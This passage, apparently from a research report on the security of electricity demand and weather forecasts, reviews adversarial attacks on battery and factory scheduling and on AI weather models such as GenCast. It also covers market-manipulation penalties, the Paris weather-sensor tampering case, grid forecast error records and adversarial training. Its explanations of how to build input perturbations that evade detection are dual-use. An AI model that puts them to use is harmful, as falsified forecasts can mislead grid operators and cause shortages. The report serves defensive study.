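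The factories may have been resilient partly because the attack was simple. The false price curve did not account for each plant's storage or limits, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that a more sophisticated curve could cause larger losses. In other respects the test favored the attacker, who knew the network's parameters and faced no automatic check of the data. The simulated factories also had to fix their purchases in advance. A factory that could bid a maximum price for each hour would depend less on the forecast.

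### Batteries

A battery that trades on the day-ahead market is more exposed to manipulated forecasts than a factory is, because it earns money only from the difference between low and high prices. A factory has to buy electricity anyway, so a bad schedule adds only a little to its large bill, but a battery that charges at the wrong time can easily lose money.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage*, Cramer (2024) simulated a grid-scale battery on every day of 2019. The attacker, who did not know the operator's price model or scheduling program, trained a substitute model to predict the battery's purchases and sales from forecasts of residual load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. The attacker then used the substitute to find changes to those forecasts that would push the battery towards trading the same amount in every hour. On 1 July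 2019, one attack led the battery to charge between 6 and 7 a.m., when the price peaked.

With either of two neural networks as the price model, the battery's profits fell quickly as the changes to the inputs grew, and eventually turned into losses. With a LASSO regression, profits fell much more slowly but were considerably lower without an attack. Cramer explains that a constant term dominates the regression's forecasts, so changes to the inputs have little effect. An operator might therefore earn more with a neural network unless attacks were frequent or severe.

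The attacker needed a record of the company's purchases and sales to train the substitute. Residual load forecasts are easy to obtain, but a battery operator has good reason to keep its trades confidential. An earlier conference abstract by Cramer, *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, compared a battery with a chlorine plant and also reported considerable losses mainly for the battery.

### Firms that gave false schedules

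Regulators have penalised firms for profiting from false information about future electricity supply. In the cases below, the firms misreported their own plans or plants, or sold power they did not have, but did not attack anyone's forecasting model.

The British case is set out in Ofgem's *Final notice regarding the imposition of a financial penalty* (2020). Ofgem, the energy regulator, found that the generating company InterGen had misled the system operator on four days in October and November 2016. British generators have to send the operator a "physical notification", their best estimate of how much each plant will produce. On each of the four days, InterGen did roughly the following:

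- Between 07:00 and 11:30, its traders told the operator that one or more plants would stop producing at noon and stay off for the rest of the day.
- The operator expected to need the plants for the evening peak, between about 17:00 and 19:00, so it paid at least one of them to keep running at its minimum level through the afternoon.
- Between 13:30 and 15:30, usually after securing this payment, the traders announced that the plants would run through the peak after all.

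InterGen had already contracted to supply electricity during the peak and had not bought enough elsewhere, so it needed to run the plants anyway. On several occasions it also overstated their minimum output, which forced the operator to buy more power. The operator paid InterGen through the balancing mechanism, the market it uses to match supply and demand in each half-hour. Ofgem notes that prices there are typically much higher than in forward markets.

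InterGen made about £12.8 million, or £3.2 million for each day of false notifications. It admitted the breach, agreed to repay the money and paid a penalty of £24.5 million, which Ofgem reduced from £35 million because the company settled early. With those amounts, a firm that cared only about money would break even at about a one-in-three chance of being caught.

In Germany, demand exceeded the available supply by dangerous amounts on several days in June 2019, and the country had to rely on its neighbours for help, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Grid agency sends warning notices after 2019 power grid strains*. The network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2020), found that Energie Vertrieb Deutschland (EVD), Optimax Energy, Centrica, Danske Commodities and Statkraft had failed to keep their purchases and sales in balance. It also ruled that companies must not include energy that is not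 available to them in their generation forecasts. Bloomberg's *German Power Traders Warned After Almost Causing Blackout* reports that EVD and Optimax had included such energy in their forecasts.

A failure to balance is not necessarily market manipulation. Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, opened separate manipulation proceedings against three firms (*Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market*, 2020). It later fined Energi Danmark €200,000 and Optimax €175,000 for offering electricity on the EPEX Spot exchange that was not available (*Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market*, 2021). The two firms did not intend to generate or buy that electricity, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German grid agency fines traders for electricity market manipulation*.

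A firm can profit from selling power that doesn't exist because it receives the exchange price and later owes only the charge for being out of balance. If it sells 100 MW for an hour at €80 per MWh and the charge is €50 per MWh, it keeps €3,000. According to early estimates for the June shortages, the exchange price was well above the charge in the relevant hours. The firms therefore profited from a gap between two prices, as in the trader's example, but they did not have to deceive a forecasting model to create it.

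These firms left evidence that an outside attacker might not leave. Ofgem could compare InterGen's notifications with its contracts and with its later notifications. A regulator cannot tell from a false value in a commercial weather feed who put it there. But an attacker who wants to profit has to hold a position in the market, so a regulator could look for traders who repeatedly earn money in hours when a forecast fails.

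### Market-abuse rules

The main European law is REMIT, the EU's 2011 regulation on wholesale energy markets, which Ofgem also applied to InterGen. Article 5 prohibits market manipulation and attempts at it, so an attack that fails to move the price could still break the law. Ofgem relied on two parts of the definition of manipulation. One covers trades and orders that use a fictitious device or other deception to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The other covers spreading information that gives such signals, if the person knew or should have known it was false.

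In InterGen's case, the orders were its offers in the balancing mechanism and the deception was the false notifications. The same reasoning would probably apply to a trader who falsified a weather feed and then bid in the auction. A competitor who misled a factory's price forecast without trading would be a less obvious case, although the rule on spreading false information might apply. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has a broadly similar rule against fraud in wholesale electricity trading.

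A firm can break these rules without intending to deceive. In *EDF Energy (Thermal Generation) Limited agrees to pay £6 million*, Ofgem found that EDF had frequently overstated the minimum output of its plants between September 2017 and March 2020. Ofgem called the breach inadvertent, but EDF still agreed to pay.

REMIT does not prohibit high prices that reflect a real shortage, as the law firm Clifford Chance (2023) points out in a briefing on the InterGen settlement. A generator may also change its plans, but its notification must be its best estimate at the time. Clifford Chance warns that a notification inconsistent with the generator's contracts is especially risky, even if the generator plans to buy the missing electricity later.

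## Incidents and documents on the security of weather data

Most attack studies assume that a false value has already reached the forecasting model. In practice, a weather reading first passes through several organisations, any of which might corrupt it or catch an error. Few cases of tampering with weather data are public. The best-documented case, at a Paris airport in April 2026, involved bets on the temperature and had no known effect on any electricity forecast.

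### From the instrument to the forecaster

Weather observations come from ground stations, buoys, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites, run mostly by national weather services and space agencies. Large forecasting centres, such as the US agency NOAA and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), combine these observations to produce global forecasts. Commercial vendors refine these forecasts and sell them to grid operators, utilities and traders. A utility that buys from two vendors may therefore get two versions of the same global forecast.

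Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data used in global forecasts, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. No forecasting centre controls all of its data sources. The study counts nearly a hundred weather satellites worldwide, including 49 run by US agencies, 14 by European ones and 3 by Chinese ones.

The centres don't simply copy observations into their models. In a step called data assimilation, they look for the state of the atmosphere that best fits both the new observations and a short-term forecast made from earlier ones. For one temperature at one place, a simplified version is to choose the x that minimises

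(x − b)² / σ_b² + (x − y)² / σ_o²

where b is the short-term forecast, y is the observation, and σ_b and σ_o are their typical errors. Suppose the forecast is 17°C, a false reading is 22°C and both typical errors are 1 degree. The best estimate is 19.5°C, so half of the false increase gets through. If nine honest instruments nearby also read 17°C and count equally, the estimate is about 17.5°C. Weather centres also usually discard readings that are very far from the short-term forecast.

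Some readings reach electricity forecasters without going through assimilation. ISO New England, for example, gets historical observations from ground stations through a vendor, so it depends on checks by the station's owner, the vendor or its own staff. An error at one station has less effect when a forecaster averages readings from many. If ERCOT gave its 49 stations equal weight, an error of 5°C at one of them would change the average by 0.1°C. If a small utility used only the local airport's readings, its temperature input would be off by the full 5°C.

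Commercial disputes can also cut off weather data. In mid-May 2026, about 400,000 home weather stations sold by La Crosse Technology stopped receiving weather data because of a dispute with eMessage, the company that broadcast it, according to franceinfo's *Un matin, plus rien !* (2026). The stations were household displays and nobody had falsified any data, but a utility that buys its weather data is also exposed to disputes between companies further up the supply chain.

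### Which security rules reach the supplier

Grid operators publish much more about how accurate their weather vendors are than about how those vendors protect the data. The industry's security rules also apply mainly to the electricity companies themselves.

The mandatory cybersecurity standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) centre on computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A false temperature in a day-ahead forecast takes hours to have any effect, so the systems that handle it may fall outside the strictest requirements. One NERC standard requires operators to plan for security risks when they buy products and services for the protected systems, but it does not bind the vendors. Another covers real-time data sent between control centres, which normally excludes a weather company's forecasts.

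The European Union's 2022 NIS2 directive goes somewhat further, requiring electricity companies, among others, to manage the security of their dealings with direct suppliers. This requirement should cover a weather vendor, but not the weather service or satellite operator that supplies the vendor. The directive covers some of those organisations directly, as public bodies or as operators of satellite ground stations.

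A supplier that follows every rule can still deliver a false reading, because the thermometer may not have measured the outside air. Encryption and digital signatures can show only that a number came from a particular station and that nobody altered it on the way.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket is an online prediction market where people bet on events, including the day's highest temperature in a city. In April 2026 it settled bets on Paris using Météo-France's automated station at Charles de Gaulle airport. A share in an outcome pays $1 if that outcome occurs, and until then its price reflects how likely traders think the outcome is.

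Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station recorded sudden rises of 4°C and 5°C on the evenings of 6 and 15 April, and that each rise set the day's highest temperature. Bettors staked about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts. Each day's volume was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperature contracts that month.

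Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported for CNN, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, that temperatures on the first day had averaged 18°C all afternoon before the jump at about 7 p.m. One account, less than a month old, won nearly $14,000 with a $735 bet, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*.

On 15 April, the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. A trader who had bet $119 that the day's high would be above 18°C made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those odds implied a chance of about 1 in 180. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager. According to Particle.news' *France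 Probes Suspected Tampering of Paris Airport Weather Sensor Tied to Polymarket Payouts*, the trader bought the shares minutes before the spike and later deleted the account.

Reports disagree on some details. DL News gives the winning temperature on 6 April as 21°C, while Kennedy and colleagues give 22°C. Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, puts one trader's profit that day at almost €30,000 and dates the second spike to 19 April. The date is probably a mistake, because Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a station at Le Bourget airport that day.

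### What is confirmed and what is rumour

Météo-France confirmed that it had filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that it had relied on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of sensor data, but it has not described the physical findings publicly. The physical findings make the case for tampering much stronger than the odd readings and winning bets alone would, because when thousands of people make long-shot bets, somebody wins whenever something unlikely happens.

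Weather enthusiasts on the forum of Infoclimat, a French climate association, suggested that someone had used a hairdryer on the sensor, and others online suggested a lighter. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, thinks a portable heat source is plausible, but nobody has confirmed the method. Nor has anyone publicly established that the winning traders had anything to do with the sensor. The police had named no suspect that spring, and no arrest, charge or official explanation appears to have become public by early December 2026.

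The most convincing public evidence is that no nearby station recorded the jump, as Bubblemaps and Hallali both found. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that authorities began to investigate after meteorologists concluded that the rise could not have been natural. Hallali also noticed that the humidity fell sharply as the temperature rose. That fits a local source of heat, because warming air by 5 degrees without adding moisture would lower a relative humidity of 60% to about 44%. A gust of warm, dry air could have the same effect, but it would be unlikely to reach only one station.

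Infoclimat's members flagged both spikes to Météo-France, the first on the evening it happened. Polymarket still paid out, and the second spike came nine days later. Météo-France disclosed its complaint on 23 April. According to Mealha, Polymarket did not cancel the contracts or refund the losing bets. A grid operator would need to catch such an error within hours, before using the reading to schedule power plants.

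It also helped that several groups had reasons to watch this station. Traders had bet on the readings, and Hallali's firm was certifying them for insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets set conditions. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the readings, so tampering with them could be dangerous. Far fewer people would check a rural station that feeds only a local demand forecast.

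### What the case means for electricity forecasts

Météo-France's account gives good reason to think that somebody reached a professional weather instrument and changed its readings. Attack studies usually assume that an attacker accesses the data by computer. The Paris case suggests that physical access to a sensor can be enough to falsify its readings, at least at one station for a few minutes.

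The motive was probably money, given the timing of the bets, but it would be much harder to profit from such an attack in electricity. A bet on the day's highest temperature pays out on a single reading, whereas a trader who falsified a demand forecast would also need the false forecast to move an electricity price. The insurance policies that Hallali's firm certifies are closer parallels, as are the temperature contracts that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange has offered since 1999. Those contracts also settle on readings from particular weather stations, and energy companies use them to protect against mild winters and cool summers.

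There is no report that the two spikes affected a grid forecast, so the case is not evidence that anyone can bias one. The spikes probably had little effect if they reached a forecast at all. If a reading were 5 degrees too high for 12 minutes, the average for that hour would be only 1 degree too high, and a forecaster for a whole region would average that station's readings with others. A forecaster that used the day's highest temperature from a single station would be more exposed, because the brief spike set that value.

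The spikes also differed greatly from the false data in attack studies. Whoever caused them needed to change only one reported maximum, and the resulting jump was obvious on a graph. Comparison with neighbouring stations exposed the spikes, but it would be much less useful against small changes spread over many places.

### Reported attacks on suppliers

Song and Wang, who developed the SARM method for fitting forecasts to corrupted records, mention a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts. They don't name the company, describe what happened or cite a source. They may mean the attack that spring on Energy Services Group, which handled electronic data for gas pipelines and energy retailers. News reports said the attack interrupted communications between pipeline companies and their customers. Either way, Song and Wang's sentence is not evidence that an attacker altered a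 demand forecast.

They also mention the 2015 attack on three Ukrainian power companies. The attackers cut off customers by operating the companies' switches remotely, so they did not need to mislead a forecast.

Intruders have broken into weather services. In 2014, NOAA confirmed that attackers had compromised four of its websites, and some of its data were unavailable while it responded. In 2016, the Australian government's cybersecurity centre reported that a foreign intelligence service had entered the Bureau of Meteorology's network in 2015 and copied documents. Neither agency reported that the intruders had changed any weather data.

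In February 2022, an attack on the satellite communications company Viasat cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 Enercon wind turbines, though the turbines kept running. An operator that forecast their output from recent measurements would have lacked some of those measurements. This is closer to Xu and Teng's experiment with missing inputs than to a false forecast.

Attackers have stolen data from weather services and interrupted the supply of energy data, but there appears to be no public case of anyone deliberately biasing a grid operator's forecast of demand, wind or solar output.

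### Why the lack of reported cases is weak evidence

The absence of public reports is stronger evidence against past attacks if attacks are likely to be noticed and disclosed, but nobody seems to have measured that likelihood. If attackers had biased ten forecasts, and each attack had a 5% chance of being recognised and made public, the chance of no public report would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each attack had a 50% chance of being made public, it would be about 0.1%.

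A modest attack seems unlikely to be discovered and made public. Forecasts are wrong every day, so an operator would probably blame an extra error of 1% or 2% on the weather. By the time anyone investigated, the vendor might have replaced the false forecast with a newer one, and an operator that had not saved the original inputs could not check them. A company that did find tampering might have to tell its regulator but not the public, and its vendor would have a commercial reason to keep quiet.

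The lack of reported incidents is better evidence against large attacks than against small ones. If a false forecast had led an operator to cut off customers, investigators would have looked closely at why too few plants were running. They could still have missed what made the forecast false, but repeated failures would be hard to hide.

### Attacks on AI weather models

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, by Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, tested whether false observations could mislead Google's GenCast, an AI weather model. GenCast predicts the next state of the atmosphere on a global grid from the last two states. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, then uses the result to predict the following state. Repeated runs with different noise give a range of possible forecasts.

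The attacker adds changes δₜ and δₜ₋₁ to the two starting states, Xₜ and Xₜ₋₁, and solves

minimise A( f(Xₜ + δₜ, Xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁) )

subject to a mean change of zero and a standard deviation of at most ε for each weather variable. Here f is the forecast and A measures how far it is from what the attacker wants, such as a storm in a particular place. Calculating the gradient through every noise-removal step would take too much computing power, so the researchers approximated it with a small number of steps at both high and low noise levels. The attacker also has to prepare the changes before the latest observations exist, and can use the model's own earlier predictions in their place.

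The researchers made the weather model GenCast predict heavy rain, hurricane-force winds and heat waves that were not coming. They also changed its forecast of Hurricane Katrina's path in 2005 to show the storm missing New Orleans. They say the changes are equivalent to altering 0.1% of the observations. If nearly a hundred satellites supply about 90% of the data, an average satellite supplies about 0.9%, so an attacker would need to alter only about a ninth of the data from one such satellite. When the researchers tried to detect the false data under ideal conditions, they caught less than 3.1% of it.

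Requiring a mean change of zero prevents the attacker from warming the whole world, but not from warming one region and cooling another. The limit on the standard deviation is also looser than a limit on each value. If the attacker changed only 1% of the grid points, each of those points could change by about ten times ε without exceeding the limit.

The test's main weakness is that the attacker changed the gridded weather data after assimilation. Someone who controlled a satellite would have to change its raw measurements and predict how the weather centre would combine them with other data. The centre might discount or reject the false values, so the attacker might need to change the satellite's data much more to have the same effect. The researchers chose a small ε to represent this difficulty, but they did not run false satellite measurements through a real assimilation system. They also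 gave the attacker the model's parameters, which is more realistic here than for most demand forecasters because developers have published the parameters of many leading AI weather models.

*Forecasting Fails* studied FourCastNet, an older AI weather model. The model's developers had added random noise to the starting weather data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the model's scale, and found that the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the original forecast. This test gives little evidence of how the model responds to deliberate changes. It may not even show that each forecast was stable, because averaging would cancel some of the differences.

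In one test, the attacker tried to make FourCastNet's forecast for 24 hours ahead look like the weather 120 hours ahead, with no limit on the changes to the starting data. The attack worked, and the researchers concluded that such models are inherently not robust to arbitrary changes. The test is weak evidence of a flaw in the model, because an attacker with no limits could replace the starting weather with the weather four days later, and even a perfect model would then produce the forecast the attacker wanted. The study's other tests, in which the changes had to be smooth and confined to one region, are much better evidence.

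A small change that produces a large error may not reveal a fault in the model, because the real atmosphere also magnifies small differences over several days. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) distinguishes adversarial changes, which exploit flaws in a model, from changes that the atmosphere could plausibly undergo, and uses GenCast to look for the second kind. One way to tell them apart would be to start a conventional, physics-based model from the same altered weather. If it also predicted the false storm, the AI model would be responding much as the atmosphere would, and replacing it with the conventional model would not remove the danger.

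Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless their data sources can be fully trusted, but the weather centre ECMWF has run an AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025. That model still starts from assimilated data, but ECMWF researchers are also exploring models that forecast directly from raw observations. Those models would skip assimilation, the step that now compares each reading with a physics-based forecast and with other instruments.

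## Operating records of large forecast errors and how operators respond

A demand forecast that is 5% too low leaves a grid with too little generation scheduled, whether an attacker or an unexpected cold front caused the error. No such attack on a grid operator is publicly known, but operators make unintentional forecast errors every day and record what happened next. Those records cover real reserves, later forecasts and human judgement, which most attack simulations omit or simplify.

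### Ordinary errors in demand, wind and solar forecasts

PJM's staff report forecast errors to members every month. The table gives the average size of the day-ahead demand error. The 2025 figures come from PJM (2025) for June and PJM (2025) for October. The rest come from Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, for January; a later report by Smith and Kimmel for June; and Smoker and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, for July.

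| Month | All hours | Daily peak hour |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1.81% | 1.83% |
| October 2025 | 1.02% | 1.26% |
| January 2026 | 1.73% | 1.87% |
| June 2026 | 1.63% | 2.09% |
| July 2026 | 1.60% | 1.77% |

Larger misses are fairly common. In July 2026, the forecast of the daily peak was off by more than 3% on seven days, too high on three and too low on four. In May 2025, the error exceeded PJM's 3% benchmark on five days (RTO Insider, *PJM Operating Committee Briefs*, 2025). Demand peaked at 159,021 MW on 15 July 2026 (Dajewski, *July Hot Weather Operations*, 2026), and the forecast was 3.47%, or about 5,500 MW, too high. Smoker and Kimmel attribute that miss to cooler weather and wildfire smoke. On all four July days when the forecast was more than 3% too low, the weather was hotter than predicted.

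Wind forecasts can miss by much more. Enverus, which sells forecasts, reports that ERCOT's day-ahead wind forecast was off by an average of 3,739 MW on 29 October 2025, or 13.2% of the capacity Enverus used as its base. The next day, the average error was 1,401 MW, or 5.0%. Enverus was advertising its own competing forecast, so it may have picked unusually bad days for ERCOT. Even the larger error is far below the 46% that Heinrich and colleagues produced in their German wind model. The two figures use different averages and forecast periods, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

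Comparable averages for solar are harder to find. PJM's records show that a fairly small solar error can matter in the evening. On 8 July 2026, PJM lost more than 1,000 MW of solar output earlier than it had forecast. Its forecast of peak demand was also 3.97% too low that day, and another 1,000 MW of scheduled supply ended at 19:00. PJM ran short of reserve for about 25 minutes.

Errors in the three kinds of forecast can therefore add up. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) grades this risk two days ahead. It counts only errors in the dangerous direction, meaning demand above the forecast or wind or solar output below it. The report grades a possible error of more than 3,000 MW in any one of the three as "high". For net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, the threshold is only 4,000 MW, presumably because the separate errors usually cancel in part. For the peak hours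 of 10 September 2026, ERCOT graded the demand risk low and the wind and solar risks medium, but the net load risk high.

### A week of forecasts that were too cold

In January 2026, PJM accidentally experienced something close to the Swiss temperature experiment. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) shows that weather forecasts were too cold throughout the week after Winter Storm Fern, even one day ahead. The temperature forecast issued on 22 January for the 27th was 6 degrees Fahrenheit too low (in effective temperature, which accounts for wind), and PJM expected a record winter peak of 147,347 MW. Its day-ahead demand forecast for the 27th was still 7.65% too high at the peak, or about 10,000 MW, and the one for the 28th was 5.41% too high.

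PJM estimated that weather 2 degrees colder than on its previous record day would add about 2,000 MW of load, or 0.7% per degree, which is close to the rate in the Ukrainian data. In the Swiss experiment, false temperatures added roughly 2 to 3 percentage points of error per degree. The comparison is rough, because PJM's day-ahead temperature error was probably smaller than 6 degrees and temperature was not the only cause of its forecast error. Still, it supports the view that most of the Swiss error came from the networks' excess sensitivity to temperature.

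School and office closures also reduced demand that week. PJM publishes its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., just before the morning peak. An accurate temperature forecast would not have removed this part of the error.

On the last three days of January, PJM's day-ahead error at the peak fell back below 3%, even though the temperature forecast issued on 27 January for the 30th was 5 degrees too cold. PJM's staff may have learned to correct for the bias, or the final day-ahead weather forecasts may have improved. The very large errors lasted two days, whereas the attackers in Chen and colleagues' simulation kept succeeding for ten weeks.

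### Winter Storm Elliott

The January error was in the safer direction, but in December 2022, when Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to most of the eastern United States, operators across the region forecast too little demand. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) compared the forecasts that eight operators made one to four days ahead with peak demand on 23 and 24 December. Only 8 of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, about as large as the errors that false temperatures caused in the Swiss networks.

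PJM's experience shows how a low forecast combines with other problems:

- For 23 December, PJM forecast a load of 126,968 MW and called more than 155,750 MW into operating capacity, according to PJM (2023). That was a margin of about 23%, because PJM knew that a storm was coming.
- At 05:45 on the 23rd, PJM forecast 119,745 MW for 8 a.m. the next day. Slides posted by ESIG put this forecast 8.62% too low, which implies an actual load of about 131,000 MW and a miss of more than 11,000 MW.
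- Between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on the 23rd, power plants broke down or reduced their output at a rate of over 2,200 MW an hour.
- At 17:30, PJM called on customers who are paid to cut their use in emergencies, which saved about 1,100 MW. It also ordered plants to run at their emergency maximum, which added about 2,400 MW.
- It repeated both steps at about 04:20 the next morning, gaining roughly 5,300 MW, and cut exports to its neighbours.
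- At 07:15, it warned that it might have to lower the grid's voltage, and soon afterwards it told transmission companies to have plans ready for disconnecting customers.
- By 8 a.m., about 57,000 MW of generation was unavailable, including plants that had been out of service before the storm.

PJM did not have to disconnect anyone, and it ended the emergency at 22:00. Utility Dive reports that PJM officials said their models had underestimated the peak by about 10%, but that they believed they had a surplus of generation. The figures support this belief, since a peak of 141,000 MW on the 23rd would still have been almost 15,000 MW below the capacity PJM had called. But more than 16,000 MW of plants committed in the day-ahead market failed to perform. On the morning of the 24th, the missing generation was about five times as large as the forecast error.

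Operators further south did disconnect customers, mainly because plants had failed. FERC and NERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023) lists disconnections of up to 3,000 MW at the Tennessee Valley Authority, over 1,900 MW at two Duke Energy companies and over 300 MW at a Kentucky utility. Two utilities in South Carolina disconnected about 90 MW each for less than 20 minutes. Owners attributed 41% of the failed capacity to mechanical or electrical problems, 31% to freezing and 24% to fuel supply. The mechanical and electrical problems became more frequent as temperatures fell. The low forecasts made the shortage worse, but nobody has worked out how much load the operators would have shed with accurate forecasts.

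Bad weather forecasts explain only part of the demand error, so securing the weather feed would have prevented only some of it. Some operators later reran their models with the actual temperatures, and the results were still wrong. Most of the models were trained on only three years of data, which contained few or no holiday weekends that cold. Operators also expected the holiday to lower demand, but it did not.

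In Chen and colleagues' simulations, an operator with a 3% reserve shed load on more than a quarter of days when its forecast was off by a similar amount. PJM shed no load despite losing far more generation than any of those simulations removed. This suggests the simulations overstate the danger of a low forecast on a day when the operator is already being careful. They may be more accurate for an ordinary day, when the operator has not called in extra plants.

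### Sizing reserves from past errors

An operator can use its error record to decide how much reserve to hold. One common approach is to cover a set share of past under-forecasts, such as 95%, and to add capacity in case a large plant fails. If PJM's errors in July 2026 were normally distributed around zero, their average size of 1.60% would correspond to a standard deviation of about 2.0%. The reserve that covers 95% of hours would then be

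1.645 × 2.0% = 3.3% of load

This calculation assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. If an attacker lowers every forecast by a further 1% of load, the error exceeds the reserve in about 12% of hours instead of 5%. If the attacker lowers every forecast by 3%, the figure is 44%. Each false forecast might still look like an ordinary miss, because PJM's error at the peak exceeds 3% several times in some months.

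An operator that regularly updates its reserve from recent forecast errors would eventually respond to a constant bias by holding more reserve. This would protect customers from shortages, but they would pay for the extra capacity. A model that learns from its recent errors could also remove the bias. An attack on only two or three days a year would hardly change the error record, so neither the operator nor the model would adjust.

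Real errors are also not normally distributed. With January 2026's average error of 1.87% at the daily peak, the same formula implies that a forecast should be 8.6% too low about once in 23 years. PJM had such a miss in 2022 and one nearly as large in the other direction just over three years later. Large errors cluster in extreme weather, so a reserve based on a whole year's errors is too small for such weather. Operators partly make up for this by scheduling extra power plants before a storm, as PJM did before Elliott. But they rely on the weather forecast to show the storm, so a false forecast of mild weather could lead them not to schedule the extra plants.

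### Later forecasts and fast plants

Forecasts usually improve as the day they cover approaches, which gives operators time to correct the schedule. On 26 June 2026, PJM expected a peak of 160,892 MW for 2 July, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). In *June Hot Weather Operations*, Dajewski (2026) puts the actual peak at 168,158 MW, not counting emergency reductions in demand. The early forecast was about 7,300 MW too low, but Dajewski says the forecast PJM later used performed well. Despite its forecast errors, PJM has also kept supply and demand within NERC's balancing limits more than 99% of the time in every month of 2025 and 2026 reported so far.

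On 2 July, PJM needed emergency measures even though the forecast was accurate. More than 18,000 MW of generation was out of service at the peak, and PJM called on customers to reduce demand by about 6,100 MW. A forecast 4% lower would have understated demand by about 6,700 MW, more than those reductions combined. On a mild day with many idle plants, the same error might have had no visible effect.

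Later forecasts help only if plants can still respond to them. During Winter Storm Elliott, 186 of PJM's generating units failed to start, and a third of these were gas plants that reported having too little fuel or none. Another 6,000 MW of steam plants that PJM had called did not come online in time for the morning peak on 24 December. A simulation in which every idle gas turbine starts on request would therefore be too optimistic for a severe cold spell.

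The gas market can also force operators to commit plants much earlier than the day before. Before Winter Storm Fern, PJM had to commit gas plants by 9 a.m. on Friday, 23 January, for the period up to Tuesday morning. Its decision therefore relied partly on a four-day-ahead forecast of Tuesday's peak, which turned out to be far too high. Gas at many eastern trading hubs cost well over $100 per million British thermal units. An efficient gas plant uses about 7 million of these units per megawatt-hour, so fuel for an unneeded plant would have cost more than $700 per megawatt-hour.

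Imports can fail for similar reasons. During Elliott, neighbouring operators had also underestimated demand and were losing power plants to the same cold, so they had little power to share. An attack on one operator's private model would leave its neighbours able to help, but false data from a weather supplier they all used might leave them unable to.

### What a human reviewer can catch

Before Elliott, the Kentucky utility and Santee Cooper, one of the two in South Carolina, raised their forecasts by hand to allow for possible error. They had the lowest average errors for 24 December, but both still had to disconnect customers during the storm. Their low errors are weak evidence for human judgement in general, because almost every forecast that day was too low and any increase would have helped. The same allowance would have made PJM's forecasts worse in late January 2026.

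Research from other industries gives mixed support for manual changes to forecasts. In a 2009 study of company sales forecasts, Robert Fildes and colleagues found that large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. A forecaster who makes a large change usually has a specific reason, such as a known sales promotion. A school closure might be a comparable reason in electricity forecasting, but a slightly false temperature gives the forecaster no reason to adjust the forecast.

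PJM explained its 147,000 MW forecast by starting from the previous winter record of about 144,000 MW and adding about 2,000 MW for growth in demand and 2,000 MW for colder weather. It concluded that the forecast was logical. The reasoning was sound, but the temperature forecast behind it was wrong. A falsified weather forecast would pass the same check if the temperatures were believable and the model responded to them normally.

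The test would be much better at exposing excess sensitivity. A reviewer who expects demand to change by about 1,000 MW per degree would question a forecast that changed by 10,000 MW when temperatures changed by 2 degrees. Human review may therefore limit an attacker to roughly the error that the false weather would justify, unless the attacker can make the weather itself look extreme. Reviewers or an automated screen can also compare the forecast with measured demand as the day goes on, and with other weather sources.

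PJM's monthly reports explain each large forecast error in only a sentence or two, so an attack could easily be mistaken for unexpected weather. For the errors on several days in July 2026, the only explanation was that temperatures were higher than forecast. That is presumably what happened, but the explanation would also have been true if someone had lowered the forecast temperatures in the feed.

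### Timing and direction

On one of the four days in July 2026 when PJM underestimated the peak, its forecast was at least 3.4% too low at the peak but only 0.05% too low on average over the whole day, because errors at other times offset the one at the peak. This happened by chance, whereas an attacker would try to produce the same pattern on a day when generating capacity was already scarce.

Unintentional errors can also offset one another. The wildfire smoke of July 2026 affected both demand and solar output, and lower demand partly makes up for less sunlight. An attacker could instead combine a low demand forecast with a high solar forecast, so that the errors add up. Unintentional errors also often coincide with problems that a false forecast could not cause. The cold that made Elliott hard to forecast also froze power plants and gas wells, so the damage in that storm cannot be used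 to estimate what a forecast attack alone would do.

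## Tests of adversarial training and certified robustness

A reviewer can question a forecast that jumps by 10,000 MW after a small change in temperature, but preventing the jump would be better. Adversarial training, which fits the model to falsified inputs, is meant to remove this excess sensitivity. Certified robustness is a proof that no input change within a stated limit can move the forecast by more than a stated amount. Researchers have tested adversarial training on several wind and demand models, but have rarely applied certification to electricity forecasts.

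### Fitting a model to its worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average error on past data as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces each example's error with the largest error an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Heinrich and colleagues solved this approximately by repeating four steps:

1. Take some past examples, each with its inputs x and true outcome y.
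2. Hold the parameters fixed and use projected gradient descent to find the changes δ that raise the error most.
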